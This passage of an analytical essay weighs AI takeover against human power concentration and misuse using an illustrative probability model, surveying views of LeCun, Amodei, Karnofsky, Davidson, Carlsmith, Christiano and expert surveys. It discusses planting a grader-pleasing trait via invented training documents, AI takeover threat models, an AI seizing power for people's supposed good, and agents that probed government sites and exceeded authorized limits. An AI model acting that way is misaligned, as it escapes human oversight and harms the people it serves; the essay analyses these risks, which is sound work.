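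There is some evidence that developers can plant a hidden trait. Hubinger describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a model on invented documents about an AI that tries to please the system grading it. They then trained the model to show some of the behaviors in the documents, and it acquired the others without being trained to show them. Trying to please a grader is very different from plotting to overthrow a government, but whoever controls the training could choose a different trait.

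At the model's baseline, AI takeover has a 12% chance and misuse 5.3%. Two people who agree completely about alignment can still disagree about where power concentration ranks. One who thinks courts, legislatures and executives' consciences will prevent a power grab might put *p* at 0.02, which gives power concentration a 1.8% chance and puts it last. One who thinks a president or an executive would probably attempt a power grab, and might well succeed, could put *p* at 0.25, which gives power concentration a 22% chance and puts it first.

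Distrust of rulers can also be a reason to fear AI takeover more. If a dictator replaces his army with machines that turn out not to be loyal, they face less resistance because the soldiers who could have stopped them are gone. Suppose this raises *t* from 0.5 to 0.7 while *p* is 0.25. Takeover rises to about 17%, but power concentration still ranks first at about 21%.

### Four combinations of trust

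People rarely trust all institutions equally. The table shows which ones each of four people would rather rely on, judging by their writing and actions.

| | Governments | AI developers | What they fear most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Trusts democracies, with legal limits | Trusts them, with outside scrutiny | Seizure of power in January 2026 (inferred), loss of control by September |
| Aschenbrenner | Trusts the American government | Doubts that they can guard their secrets | A dictatorship that gets superintelligence first |
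| LeCun | Distrusts them as gatekeepers | Trusts them to build safe AI, but not a few of them to control it | Control of AI by a handful of companies |
| Dickens | Doubts that they will act | Doubts that they will take enough care | Extinction through misaligned AI |

Amodei's trust depends on checks. According to Fortune (2025), he opposed a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Aschenbrenner and Yann LeCun both fear concentrated power, but Aschenbrenner's answer to a foreign dictatorship involves secrecy and state control, which LeCun regards as ways of concentrating power.

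LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) interviewed him under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Trust is part of the reason LeCun is optimistic about AI risk. The Decoder reports his argument that AI isn't an uncontrollable force of nature, because people and organizations build it and are capable of doing the right things. He thinks calls to regulate research imply that these people are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. Belrose and Pope are optimistic because developers have unusually good tools for shaping an AI system, while LeCun's optimism also depends on trusting the people who use those tools.

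He has technical reasons too. In Seoul in October, he called AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems aren't intelligent enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also expects progress to be gradual across many fields, so that no superhuman system can suddenly appear. In the model, these are reasons for a low *t*, while his trust in developers is a reason for a low *d*.

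LeCun fears that if governments regulated open-source AI, a few American and Chinese companies would control the platforms everyone uses, which he considers a grave risk to democracy and cultural diversity. He also objects to governments acting as gatekeepers. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he compared the US government's block on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models to a ban on the printing press.

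LeCun also suspects the motives of people who warn about AI. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack, he told a senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that use regulation to shut out competitors. A year later he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to make open models illegal and stay in control, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

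The suspicion has some basis. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. But Anthropic would gain from restrictions even if everything Amodei said about the danger were true, so the motive alone doesn't show that he is wrong. Supporters of open models can have commercial motives too. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has promoted open models, argued in a newspaper essay that treating an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path would be dangerous, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*.

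Whether LeCun's remedy of open models helps depends on what kind of behavior people distrust. Open models help if the worry is that a few companies will abuse their control, because they let more organizations compete. But if the worry is carelessness, each additional developer adds to the risk. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with five developers and 33% with twenty.

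### Caution or competition?

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out a related choice between two ways of viewing AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing this technology too fast, so countries and companies should cooperate and slow down. In the "competition" frame, who develops it first matters most, so people should help the right country or company win. Each frame supports actions that look harmful in the other.

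Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as generally the worst future. Next in his ranking is a world in which people control their AI but rival groups race to expand, which could lead to outcomes such as war or permanent rule by one person. Negotiated limits between countries would be better. Best of all would be enough cooperation to put off irreversible decisions while people worked out what kind of future they wanted.

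Karnofsky says people who think alignment is very hard tend to favor the caution frame, while those who think it is easy tend to favor the competition frame, because they expect whoever builds advanced AI first to be able to use it effectively. This is close to the single-crux hypothesis, but he adds that many thorny questions would remain even if everyone knew how hard alignment was. These include how fast AI will progress, whether governments or companies should lead, and whether some governments would use AI more carefully and humanely than others. When he asks which governments are least likely to use AI to entrench one group's power, he says there are none he feels great about.

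Alignment difficulty therefore can't settle the disagreement even within the competition frame. A person who believes alignment is easy still has to decide whom to help, and if nobody deserves the lead, easy alignment is a reason to fear the winner. Hard alignment isn't always a reason to slow down now, either. As Karnofsky notes, a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to gain a lead large enough that it can take its time later. That plan works only if the leader then slows down.

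Karnofsky worries that people will overrate the importance of competition because they get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about avoiding an impersonal disaster, they are too sure who the good guys are, and speeding up AI is lucrative. If he is right, some of the trust people place in their own country or company comes from what they already want to do.

He also cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, to show how little they agree about the difficulty of alignment. Their estimates ranged from below 5% to above 95%. But one of the survey's two questions was about the existential risk from humanity not doing enough technical safety research. Respondents could give a low answer because they think the problem is easy or because they trust people to do the work, so part of the spread may reflect trust in developers and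 funders.

### Promises, pauses and an accord

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old version defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

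Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Second, the political climate has turned against regulation. Third, one company may be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The policy document, which PC Gamer quotes, adds that if careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

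Supporters can point out that the old policy changed behavior. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But critics can note that Anthropic gave up the commitment before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust. He notes that Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, advocated the change and thinks specific commitments were a mistake.

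Since the revision, Anthropic may work just as hard on safety as before, but nobody can rely on a rule that would make it stop. A person who had counted on that rule has reason to raise *d*. So does anyone who accepts Anthropic's own argument, because it implies that the least careful developer will largely determine how much care AI gets. Anthropic has also become the first AI lab to sell its shares to the public, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Its new owners may object to expensive delays.

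According to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October.

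Someone who trusts developers can point out that OpenAI gave up time and revenue when no law required it to. Someone who doesn't can point out that these pauses came after agents had attacked Hugging Face and probed government websites, and that OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Even a careless company would probably have paused after such embarrassing incidents, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI is careful. The shelved model is better evidence, because OpenAI held it back before public release, after its own tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits.

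On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Someone who trusts both the government and the companies would see them agreeing on outside checks within weeks, while someone who trusts neither would see the companies still supervising themselves, with the blessing of a president who had said days earlier that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

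These events are mostly evidence about care, and therefore about *d*. The best evidence about *p* from the same year may be the US government's block on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which shows that a government is already willing to decide who may use the strongest AI. Supporters could defend the block as a precaution against misuse, while LeCun sees it as a way to keep people ignorant. An audit of whether a company can control its models will not settle that argument, because a company could pass and then supply a president with an army that obeys only him.

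## How bad is rule by a few humans compared with rule by AI?

A president whose army obeys only him might rule brutally, or he might leave most people richer than they are today. The same is true of a misaligned AI that takes control. Two people can agree on how likely each kind of takeover is and still rank the risks differently by expected loss, because they disagree about how bad each kind of rule would be.

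The illustrative model can represent how bad each outcome is with a severity weight. An outcome with a weight of 2 is twice as bad as one with a weight of 1, and expected loss is probability multiplied by weight. In the table, AI takeover and misuse each have a weight of 1, and only the weight of power concentration varies.

| Weight of power concentration | AI takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
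|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 12 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 17.6 | 5.3 |

Power concentration ranks first if human tyranny is weighted as more than about 1.36 times as bad as an AI takeover, and third if it is weighted as less than 0.6 times as bad. Neither view is extreme. Someone who thinks tyranny would be half as bad ranks power concentration third, and someone who thinks it would be 1.5 times as bad ranks it first.

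Alignment difficulty still affects how much weight power concentration needs to rank above takeover. That threshold is the probability of takeover divided by the probability of power concentration. If *d*, the chance that the AI is misaligned, is 0.9, power concentration needs a weight above 5.6. If *d* is 0.05, it needs a weight above 0.2 to rank above takeover, but above 0.6 to rank above misuse as well and come first. The 0.6 threshold doesn't depend on *d*, but it would drop to 0.12 if misuse had a weight of only 0.2, which may be more realistic because most attacks would leave civilization able to recover.

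### Davidson's case that human rule would be worse

Davidson (2025), who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, has three main premises.

The first is that an average AI system will live up to human moral standards better than an average person does. Evolution often rewarded people's ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still often get away with both. Developers, by contrast, reward AI for being helpful and honest, and they can monitor its actions and even its thoughts far more closely than any society can monitor its members.

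The ruler will be a person or AI that chose to seize power, so the average person or AI isn't what matters. Davidson's second premise is that this selects for especially bad humans. People willing to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to hurt people out of spite. Davidson adds that ruthless people are often cruel as a means to an end, so a ruler with secure power and abundant resources might behave better than he did while gaining power.

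The selection effect makes the AI look worse too, since a takeover means that alignment failed. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, and would be weaker evidence about whether its values were good. An AI could care about human welfare and seize power because it thought it would look after people better than they could look after themselves.

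The share of AI rulers with alien values depends heavily on how often decent AI systems would seize power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of AI systems have decent values and 5% have alien ones, and that an alien system with the opportunity to seize power takes it 60% of the time. If a decent system does so 1% of the time, 76% of the AI rulers will be alien. If it does so 10% of the time, only 24% will be. Both cases start from the same mostly decent population, so we can't tell which case we are in from how nice today's chatbots are.

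The third premise concerns competence. Davidson expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid enormous mistakes, such as mishandling threats or dangerous new technologies, and he thinks this matters a great deal. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. A human who had used AI to conquer the world would have such advice, so the premise depends on whether that human would follow it.

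Davidson identifies the main weakness in his own argument. Developers increasingly train AI in automated environments that reward it for finishing tasks, making steady progress and using resources well. These drives don't make a good ruler, and an AI that had them might waste large parts of the future. The first version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* also says that an AI might do nothing of value, and that a human is less likely to do nothing of value.

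In a LessWrong reply to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Hubinger (evhub) says he thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. Another commenter answered that developers could still shape an AI's values by choosing its training data.

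If Hubinger is right, how bad someone thinks AI takeover would be depends partly on their beliefs about alignment. Suppose takeover has a severity weight of 0.5 when *d* is 0.05 and 1 when *d* is 0.9. Between those values, its probability in the model rises from 2% to 36%, a factor of 18, while its expected loss rises from 1 to 36, a factor of 36. This supports the single-crux hypothesis, but it doesn't settle how bad a human ruler would be.

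### The case that AI rule would be worse

The simplest reason to fear rule by AI more than rule by a few humans is that AI is more likely to kill everyone. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people. Whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower in fear, they need other people to be alive, while an AI that wants computing power does not.

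Another commenter replied that no human has ever had this kind of power. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed its cooperation. A dictator with advanced AI could replace anyone he disliked with machines that were funnier, friendlier and harder working, and might see little reason to keep billions of strangers around. The two commenters ended up disagreeing about whether artificial company would satisfy people. The popularity of chatbot companions is some evidence that it satisfies many of them, but few users have had to give up all human company for a chatbot.

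A second reason is that a tyranny can end, unlike extinction. Rulers die, change their minds, quarrel with their heirs or decide to share power. If a tyranny is as bad as extinction while it lasts, but has some chance of giving way to a good future fairly soon, its weight is roughly 1 minus that chance. A 40% chance lowers the weight to 0.6, where power concentration drops to third place.

Judging by history, 40% is far too low, since every dictator so far has died and most of their regimes have ended. But AI may make history a poor guide. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before. A dictator's AI soldiers would never defect, and could keep enforcing his instructions after his death. He might also live a very long time if AI transformed medicine.

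The loss of all human influence is harder to weigh. Under a human dictator, at least one person still decides what happens, and he probably likes music, jokes and children. But most people would have no more say than under an AI. Unless the dictator is easier to persuade than the AI, the advantage of having a human in charge depends entirely on what he wants.

### Carlsmith on trusting human values

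The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) how much better other people's values are than an AI's. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", meaning that a future run on slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. An AI that cared about happiness but not about boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect experience forever. The general worry is that two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but disagree completely when something powerful pursues each to its limit.

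This argument applies to humans as well as AI. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian wants as little suffering as possible. They would agree about most everyday choices, but if each had unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Carlsmith has friends who would be content for people to have wonderful experiences inside a simulation, an outcome Yudkowsky counts among the ways to lose nearly everything of value. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that each person should trust no ruler but their present self.

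Someone who fears AI rule because AI values would be slightly off has to explain why a human stranger's values are close enough. They could answer that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. They could also answer that small differences in values do less harm than Yudkowsky thinks, but then the values of an AI trained on human writing might be close enough too.

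Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned it into paperclips, but he also thinks the danger comes largely from any agent having unchecked power. People with different values live together now because laws, rivals and hard limits restrict what any of them can do, so their safety doesn't depend on how a neighbor would act as dictator.

Values still matter under a balance of power, though. If every powerful AI is indifferent to people, competition among them won't protect anyone, so something that cares about people has to hold a share of the power. Carlsmith's later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* rejects the idea that developers must build AI they would trust as dictator of the universe. If he is right, alignment is an easier target than the fragility argument implies, provided that no system ever gets that much power.

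### Christiano on unaligned AI

In 2018, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would make good use of the universe beyond Earth if people handed it control, leaving aside what would happen to people on Earth. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

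Christiano strongly rejected the view that people should welcome whatever their AI descendants choose to do. Those who hold it compare AI to children, but he thought it just as fair to compare it to companies, and an automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxies maximizing something like profit might create nothing worth having. He also warned against confusing whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether it should run the universe. An AI might be conscious and deserve kindness, and still be a terrible choice to run the universe. Companies will be able to build AI that seems more sympathetic than people do, which will make the confusion worse.

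Christiano also thought some unaligned AIs could be good successors. In his main example, which was deliberately far-fetched, developers could simulate evolution until it produced a civilization, check that its members were kind, and then hand over control. These beings would be unaligned, because nobody had designed them to do what humans want, but their values would come from much the same process as ours. He thought it would be odd to call a future run by them worthless, and saw the search for good successors as a possible plan B if aligning AI proved too difficult.

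When he forced himself to guess, Christiano estimated that the value unaligned AI creates on its own terms would recover 25% of what people lose by failing to align it. He said that more thought could move the figure to zero or to more than 90%. In the illustrative model, a 25% recovery lowers the weight of takeover to 0.75 and its expected loss to 9, slightly above the 8.8 for power concentration. A 90% recovery lowers the loss to 1.2, which ranks takeover last. The ranking can therefore change within Christiano's range of uncertainty even if the probabilities stay the same.

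*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people assume a recovery of about zero because they picture the paperclip maximizer. Its evidence includes a Twitter poll, which is weak support, but the paperclip maximizer is indeed unlike most of the AI systems that developers might build by mistake.

Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that was probably good, because aligned AI leaves people free to keep thinking before they do anything irreversible. If a dictator controlled the aligned AI, only the dictator would have that freedom, so Christiano's argument for alignment is also an argument against letting one person control the aligned AI.

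### How much do future people count?

If only people alive today matter, extinction would mean the loss of about eight billion lives, and a tyranny that fed and housed them all would be far less bad. If future people matter just as much, nearly everything at stake lies in later centuries, and the main question is what the ruler does with that time.

*Better Futures*, published by Forethought, which also published Davidson's note, puts rough numbers on this. It supposes a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive, and that a future in which it does is only 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk to survival would then gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%).

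With these numbers, the weight of tyranny depends on which future it is measured against, a choice people rarely state. Suppose a dictator's future would be 5% as good as the best one. Measured against the best future, extinction loses 100 points and dictatorship loses 95, so dictatorship has a weight of 0.95. Measured against the future people would otherwise get, which is 10% as good as the best one, extinction loses 10 points and dictatorship loses 5, so the weight is 0.5. If we treat both takeover and misuse as extinction, power concentration ranks second when measured against the best future and third when measured against the likely one. The likely future is usually the relevant comparison for someone choosing what to work on, because preventing a coup doesn't bring about the best future.

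Caring about the far future can also make AI rule look better. Forethought has published an argument for eventually handing many decisions to AI that pursues what is good. The reasoning is that the default future is likely to be poor and human values will drift anyway, so AI only has to beat a low standard. Under the proposed compromise, today's values would govern the space around Earth, and AI would use distant regions to create as much value as possible. The proposal assumes the AI is trying to do good, and an AI that had seized power might not be.

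### A dictator who brings plenty

Suppose a ruler gives everyone a large income, excellent medicine and as much leisure as they want. Nobody goes to prison, and nobody can remove him. Hadshar, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours about a similar scenario, in which politicians win elections by offering material benefits and people go along with it because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

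Someone who cares only about welfare might give this a weight of 0.1 or less, but someone who cares about freedom from domination would give it more. On the second view, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master can stop being kind at any time. Barak objects for this kind of reason to living under a small unelected group, even if everyone is well off. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) applies a similar concern to the far future. It argues that people should adapt existing liberal institutions, and that even a "long reflection", in which humanity puts off irreversible choices while it works out its values, could become illiberal in practice.

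Rule by a few humans could also be bad for reasons besides the loss of freedom. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that a society with a permanent ruling caste would be static and leave no room for ambition, which could make people's lives worse in ways that income doesn't measure. It adds that rulers who no longer need people have less incentive to care about them. A welfare-minded person therefore has reason to ask how long material abundance would last, and to give the risk of such rule more weight.

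### An AI that leaves people comfortable

Now suppose a misaligned AI takes control, gives people the same comforts, and uses the rest of the universe for its own purposes. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives one reason to think it wouldn't be cruel. Farmers make animals suffer because they want something from them, but an advanced AI would have nothing to gain from exploiting humans. This makes cruelty less likely, but doesn't explain why the AI would keep anyone comfortable.

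On welfare alone, rule by a few humans and rule by AI are about equally bad for people on Earth. They are also close for someone who objects to domination, since nobody can remove either ruler, though a human dictator may be slightly better because he might die or relent. Barak's *All Watched Over* (2026) treats the two cases as one worry, that power will end up with a few entities or with the AI itself.

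Whether rule by a few humans is better or worse than rule by AI depends partly on the value of AI lives. If the AI's projects include conscious beings who flourish, its future might be worth far more than one in which a dictator builds palaces. The dictator's wealth may also depend on billions of AI workers, and if they can suffer, he could be running the largest slave state in history. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI that deserves moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to keep it aligned and to treat it well. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious, so the value of their lives could change the ranking a great deal or not at all.

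The next table applies four moral views to the two cases. Every row uses the model's baseline probabilities. The weights are invented, and misuse keeps its weight of 1.

| What the person cares about | Weight of takeover | Weight of power concentration | Takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comfort of people alive today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Freedom from domination | 1 | 1 | 12 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
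| All future lives, including those of AI | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Future human lives only | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Each of the three sources ranks first in at least one row. But the table assumes that every takeover leaves people comfortable, whereas Christiano estimated in 2023 that about half of takeovers would kill most people. If those takeovers have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.1, the average weight is 0.55. For the person in the first row, the expected loss from takeover then rises from 1.2 to 6.6, which puts takeover ahead of misuse.

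## Are the other disagreements really disagreements about alignment difficulty?

In the illustrative model, beliefs about speed, agency, attack and defense, institutions and morality could each change the ranking while alignment difficulty stayed the same. A defender of the single-crux hypothesis can reply that real people's views of difficulty would change too. Someone who expects fast progress will usually expect alignment to be harder, so their view of difficulty may already reflect their belief about speed, which was supposed to be a separate influence on the ranking.

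### What a belief about difficulty can contain

The speed of AI progress is the clearest case, because it affects how hard alignment is. Researchers learn to align AI partly by studying systems that go wrong. If a new generation of AI arrives every two years, they have time to find a fault, fix it and check that the fix still works in the next model. If one arrives every two months, they have to rely on methods that nobody has tried on anything so capable. The top levels of Martin's difficulty scale assume a sudden jump in capability, so someone who places alignment at a high level is partly expressing a belief about speed.

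Agency works similarly. A translation program only has to translate well, and people can check whether it does. A system that pursues goals for years needs goals that still make sense in situations its developers never imagined. So someone who expects AI to remain a tool will probably say alignment is easy.

The earlier calculation for speed kept *d*, the chance that AI systems are misaligned, at 0.3 for everyone. But someone who expects a fast takeoff might put it at 0.5, and someone who expects a slow one at 0.1. With the calculation's other inputs unchanged, takeover gets 32% in the fast case, well ahead of power concentration at 17%. In the slow case it gets 1.6% and ranks below both human dangers. If a survey asked these two people how hard alignment is, their answers would match their rankings, as the hypothesis predicts.

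But people can arrive at the same difficulty for different reasons. One person may think today's techniques are poor but that researchers have decades to improve them. Another may think the techniques are good but that researchers have only months. If both settle on a *d* of 0.3, then under the model the first person still ranks misuse highest and the second ranks power concentration highest.

A view about alignment doesn't obviously include beliefs about the balance between attack and defense, whether rulers would abuse obedient AI, or how bad their rule would be.

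### The trouble with a broader definition

A defender could broaden "difficulty" to cover those beliefs as well, since people who agree about the technical problem can still rank the risks differently, as Barak and Aschenbrenner do. But if difficulty means everything that could make AI turn out badly, any disagreement about the risks is a disagreement about difficulty, so the hypothesis is true by definition and doesn't explain why people rank the risks differently.

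Most people who estimate the total risk seem to use the narrower meaning. *P(doom)* commonly means a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several factors behind such estimates, including alignment difficulty, how soon advanced AI arrives, how well institutions can govern it and how it might fail.

The best compromise is probably *d*. It accounts for the speed of progress, the kind of AI people build and how hard developers try, but someone can estimate it without first deciding which risk is worst. That makes the hypothesis testable, and the two people who agree on 0.3 are a counterexample to it.

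### Sharing our values or trading with us

People disagree even about the narrow meaning of alignment. Christiano has defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI might try to do that because it shares the operator's goals, or because the operator pays it.

Some optimists think alignment only has to produce AI that keeps its bargains. An AI that cares only about paperclips could keep a company's accounts and spend its wages on paperclips, and they think a whole society could work this way. They argue that takeovers are risky, wars are wasteful, and a very capable AI could get rich legally. AI systems might even have a reason to leave retired humans' savings alone, since newer systems will make them obsolete one day too, and they wouldn't want a custom of robbing the obsolete.

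Critics reply that people don't trade with farm animals, and that a bargain lasts only while each side has something the other wants. Optimists answer that AI, unlike animals, could sign contracts and share a legal system with us. This difference explains how trade could start better than why it would continue once humans had little left to offer. If trade fails, people need AI that shares their values very closely, which is much harder to build.

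An optimist might think that 90% of goal-pursuing systems will have the wrong values, but that these systems will have only a 5% chance of taking over because most will prefer to trade. With the rest of the model at its baseline, takeover then has a 3.6% chance and ranks last. If he counted every AI that keeps its bargains as aligned, he might instead say that 9% of systems will be misaligned and that those will have a 50% chance of taking over. Takeover would still have a 3.6% chance, but his estimate of how hard alignment is would fall by a factor of ten.

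A pessimist might agree about the 90% but think trade won't hold, and so give those systems a 50% chance of taking over. She gets 36% and ranks takeover first. Whether the two disagree about alignment difficulty depends on which definition a survey gives them, but either way they disagree about economics and power.

### A shared outlook

These beliefs might also have a common cause. According to 80,000 Hours, skeptics about AI risk tend to see change as gradual. A person with that outlook might expect slow progress, easy alignment and institutions that adapt in time, without inferring any of these from the others.

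A common cause could make alignment difficulty look like a crux when it isn't. Imagine 100 people, half of whom expect gradual change and half sudden change. In the gradual half, 80% think alignment is easy and 80% rank a human danger first. In the sudden half, both figures are 20%. Within each half, the two beliefs are unrelated. Across all 100 people, 68% of those who think alignment is easy rank a human danger first, compared with 32% of those who think it is hard. A survey would show a strong link, yet persuading someone that alignment was easy would not change their ranking.

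There is some evidence of such bundles of belief. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About a tenth replied, and the final sample of 111 rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

Field found that the answers tended to fall into two groups. People with an "AI as controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with an "AI as uncontrollable agent" view tended to agree that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner.

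These groups of beliefs don't correspond to alignment difficulty. The statement about goals is closest to *g*, the chance that people build goal-pursuing systems and come to rely on them. The statement about the off switch is closest to *t*, the chance that misaligned systems succeed in taking over. None of the nine statements was about how hard alignment is or which risk is greatest.

The groups are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that strength one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of people must have held beliefs from both groups, because 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them.

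Field suggests that some skeptics may not know the research. In the sample, 63% had never heard of the instrumental convergence argument about power-seeking, or had heard only its name. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry could just as easily be the cause of their knowledge as the result of it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated.

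The survey included a small test of this. Participants read either one of three warnings about powerful technology or an ordinary news article, then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and no text had a detectable effect. One short text is a weak intervention, and only 87 people got past this stage, but the result is what one would expect if the beliefs come from a general outlook.

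The survey is small, and people who care about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Its averages for safety researchers come from at most ten people, mainly from one fellowship in Cambridge. It also came out well before the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed some people's views on off switches.

### Design or emergence?

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often cover AI. They collected 463 transcripts, from 2018 to April 2025, and had two language models separately break each guest's argument into premises and a conclusion. A third model combined their results.

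This produced 82 arguments about extinction or similar catastrophes, 26 of them optimistic, 43 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each disagreement, the models looked for the root, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another one. The last column shows how often each type would be the root if that depended only on how common that type of premise was.

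| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 36.9% | 28.0% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Definitional | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Moral | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Truong and colleagues sorted the causal disagreements into 12 themes and saw the same tension in all of them. Some guests think of AI as something people design and can therefore control, while others think it emerges from training with properties nobody chose or can predict.

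That sounds a lot like alignment difficulty, and in one example it is. LeCun argued that people can control AI's behavior through design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models picked the question of control as the root of their disagreement, although LeCun had also argued that progress would be gradual and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.

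A fuller catalogue by Truong and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. It sorts 216 arguments about existential risk into five debates. Of these arguments, 64 (about 30%) belong to the debate about whether people can engineer AI's motives and keep control of it. The other four debates are about how quickly AI could become decisive, whether the danger comes from human misuse or from AI itself, whether AI would protect humanity or replace it, and how urgent precautions are.

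Even in the debate about control, only one of the 29 optimistic arguments depended mainly on alignment succeeding. The most common argument was that AI didn't evolve and so has no drive to dominate, which is a claim about agency.

The debate about misuse is the closest to a dispute over rankings. In eight arguments, optimists claimed that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who use it. Pessimists often agreed that these people are a danger, and seven of their arguments were about governments or companies using AI to control everyone else. The two sides disagreed over whether this danger replaces the danger from AI itself or adds to it.

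Moral disagreement was almost never the root cause, but this is little evidence on whether rule by a few humans is worse than rule by AI. An optimist and a pessimist can both think extinction is terrible and still disagree about which tyranny would be worse. Guests also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

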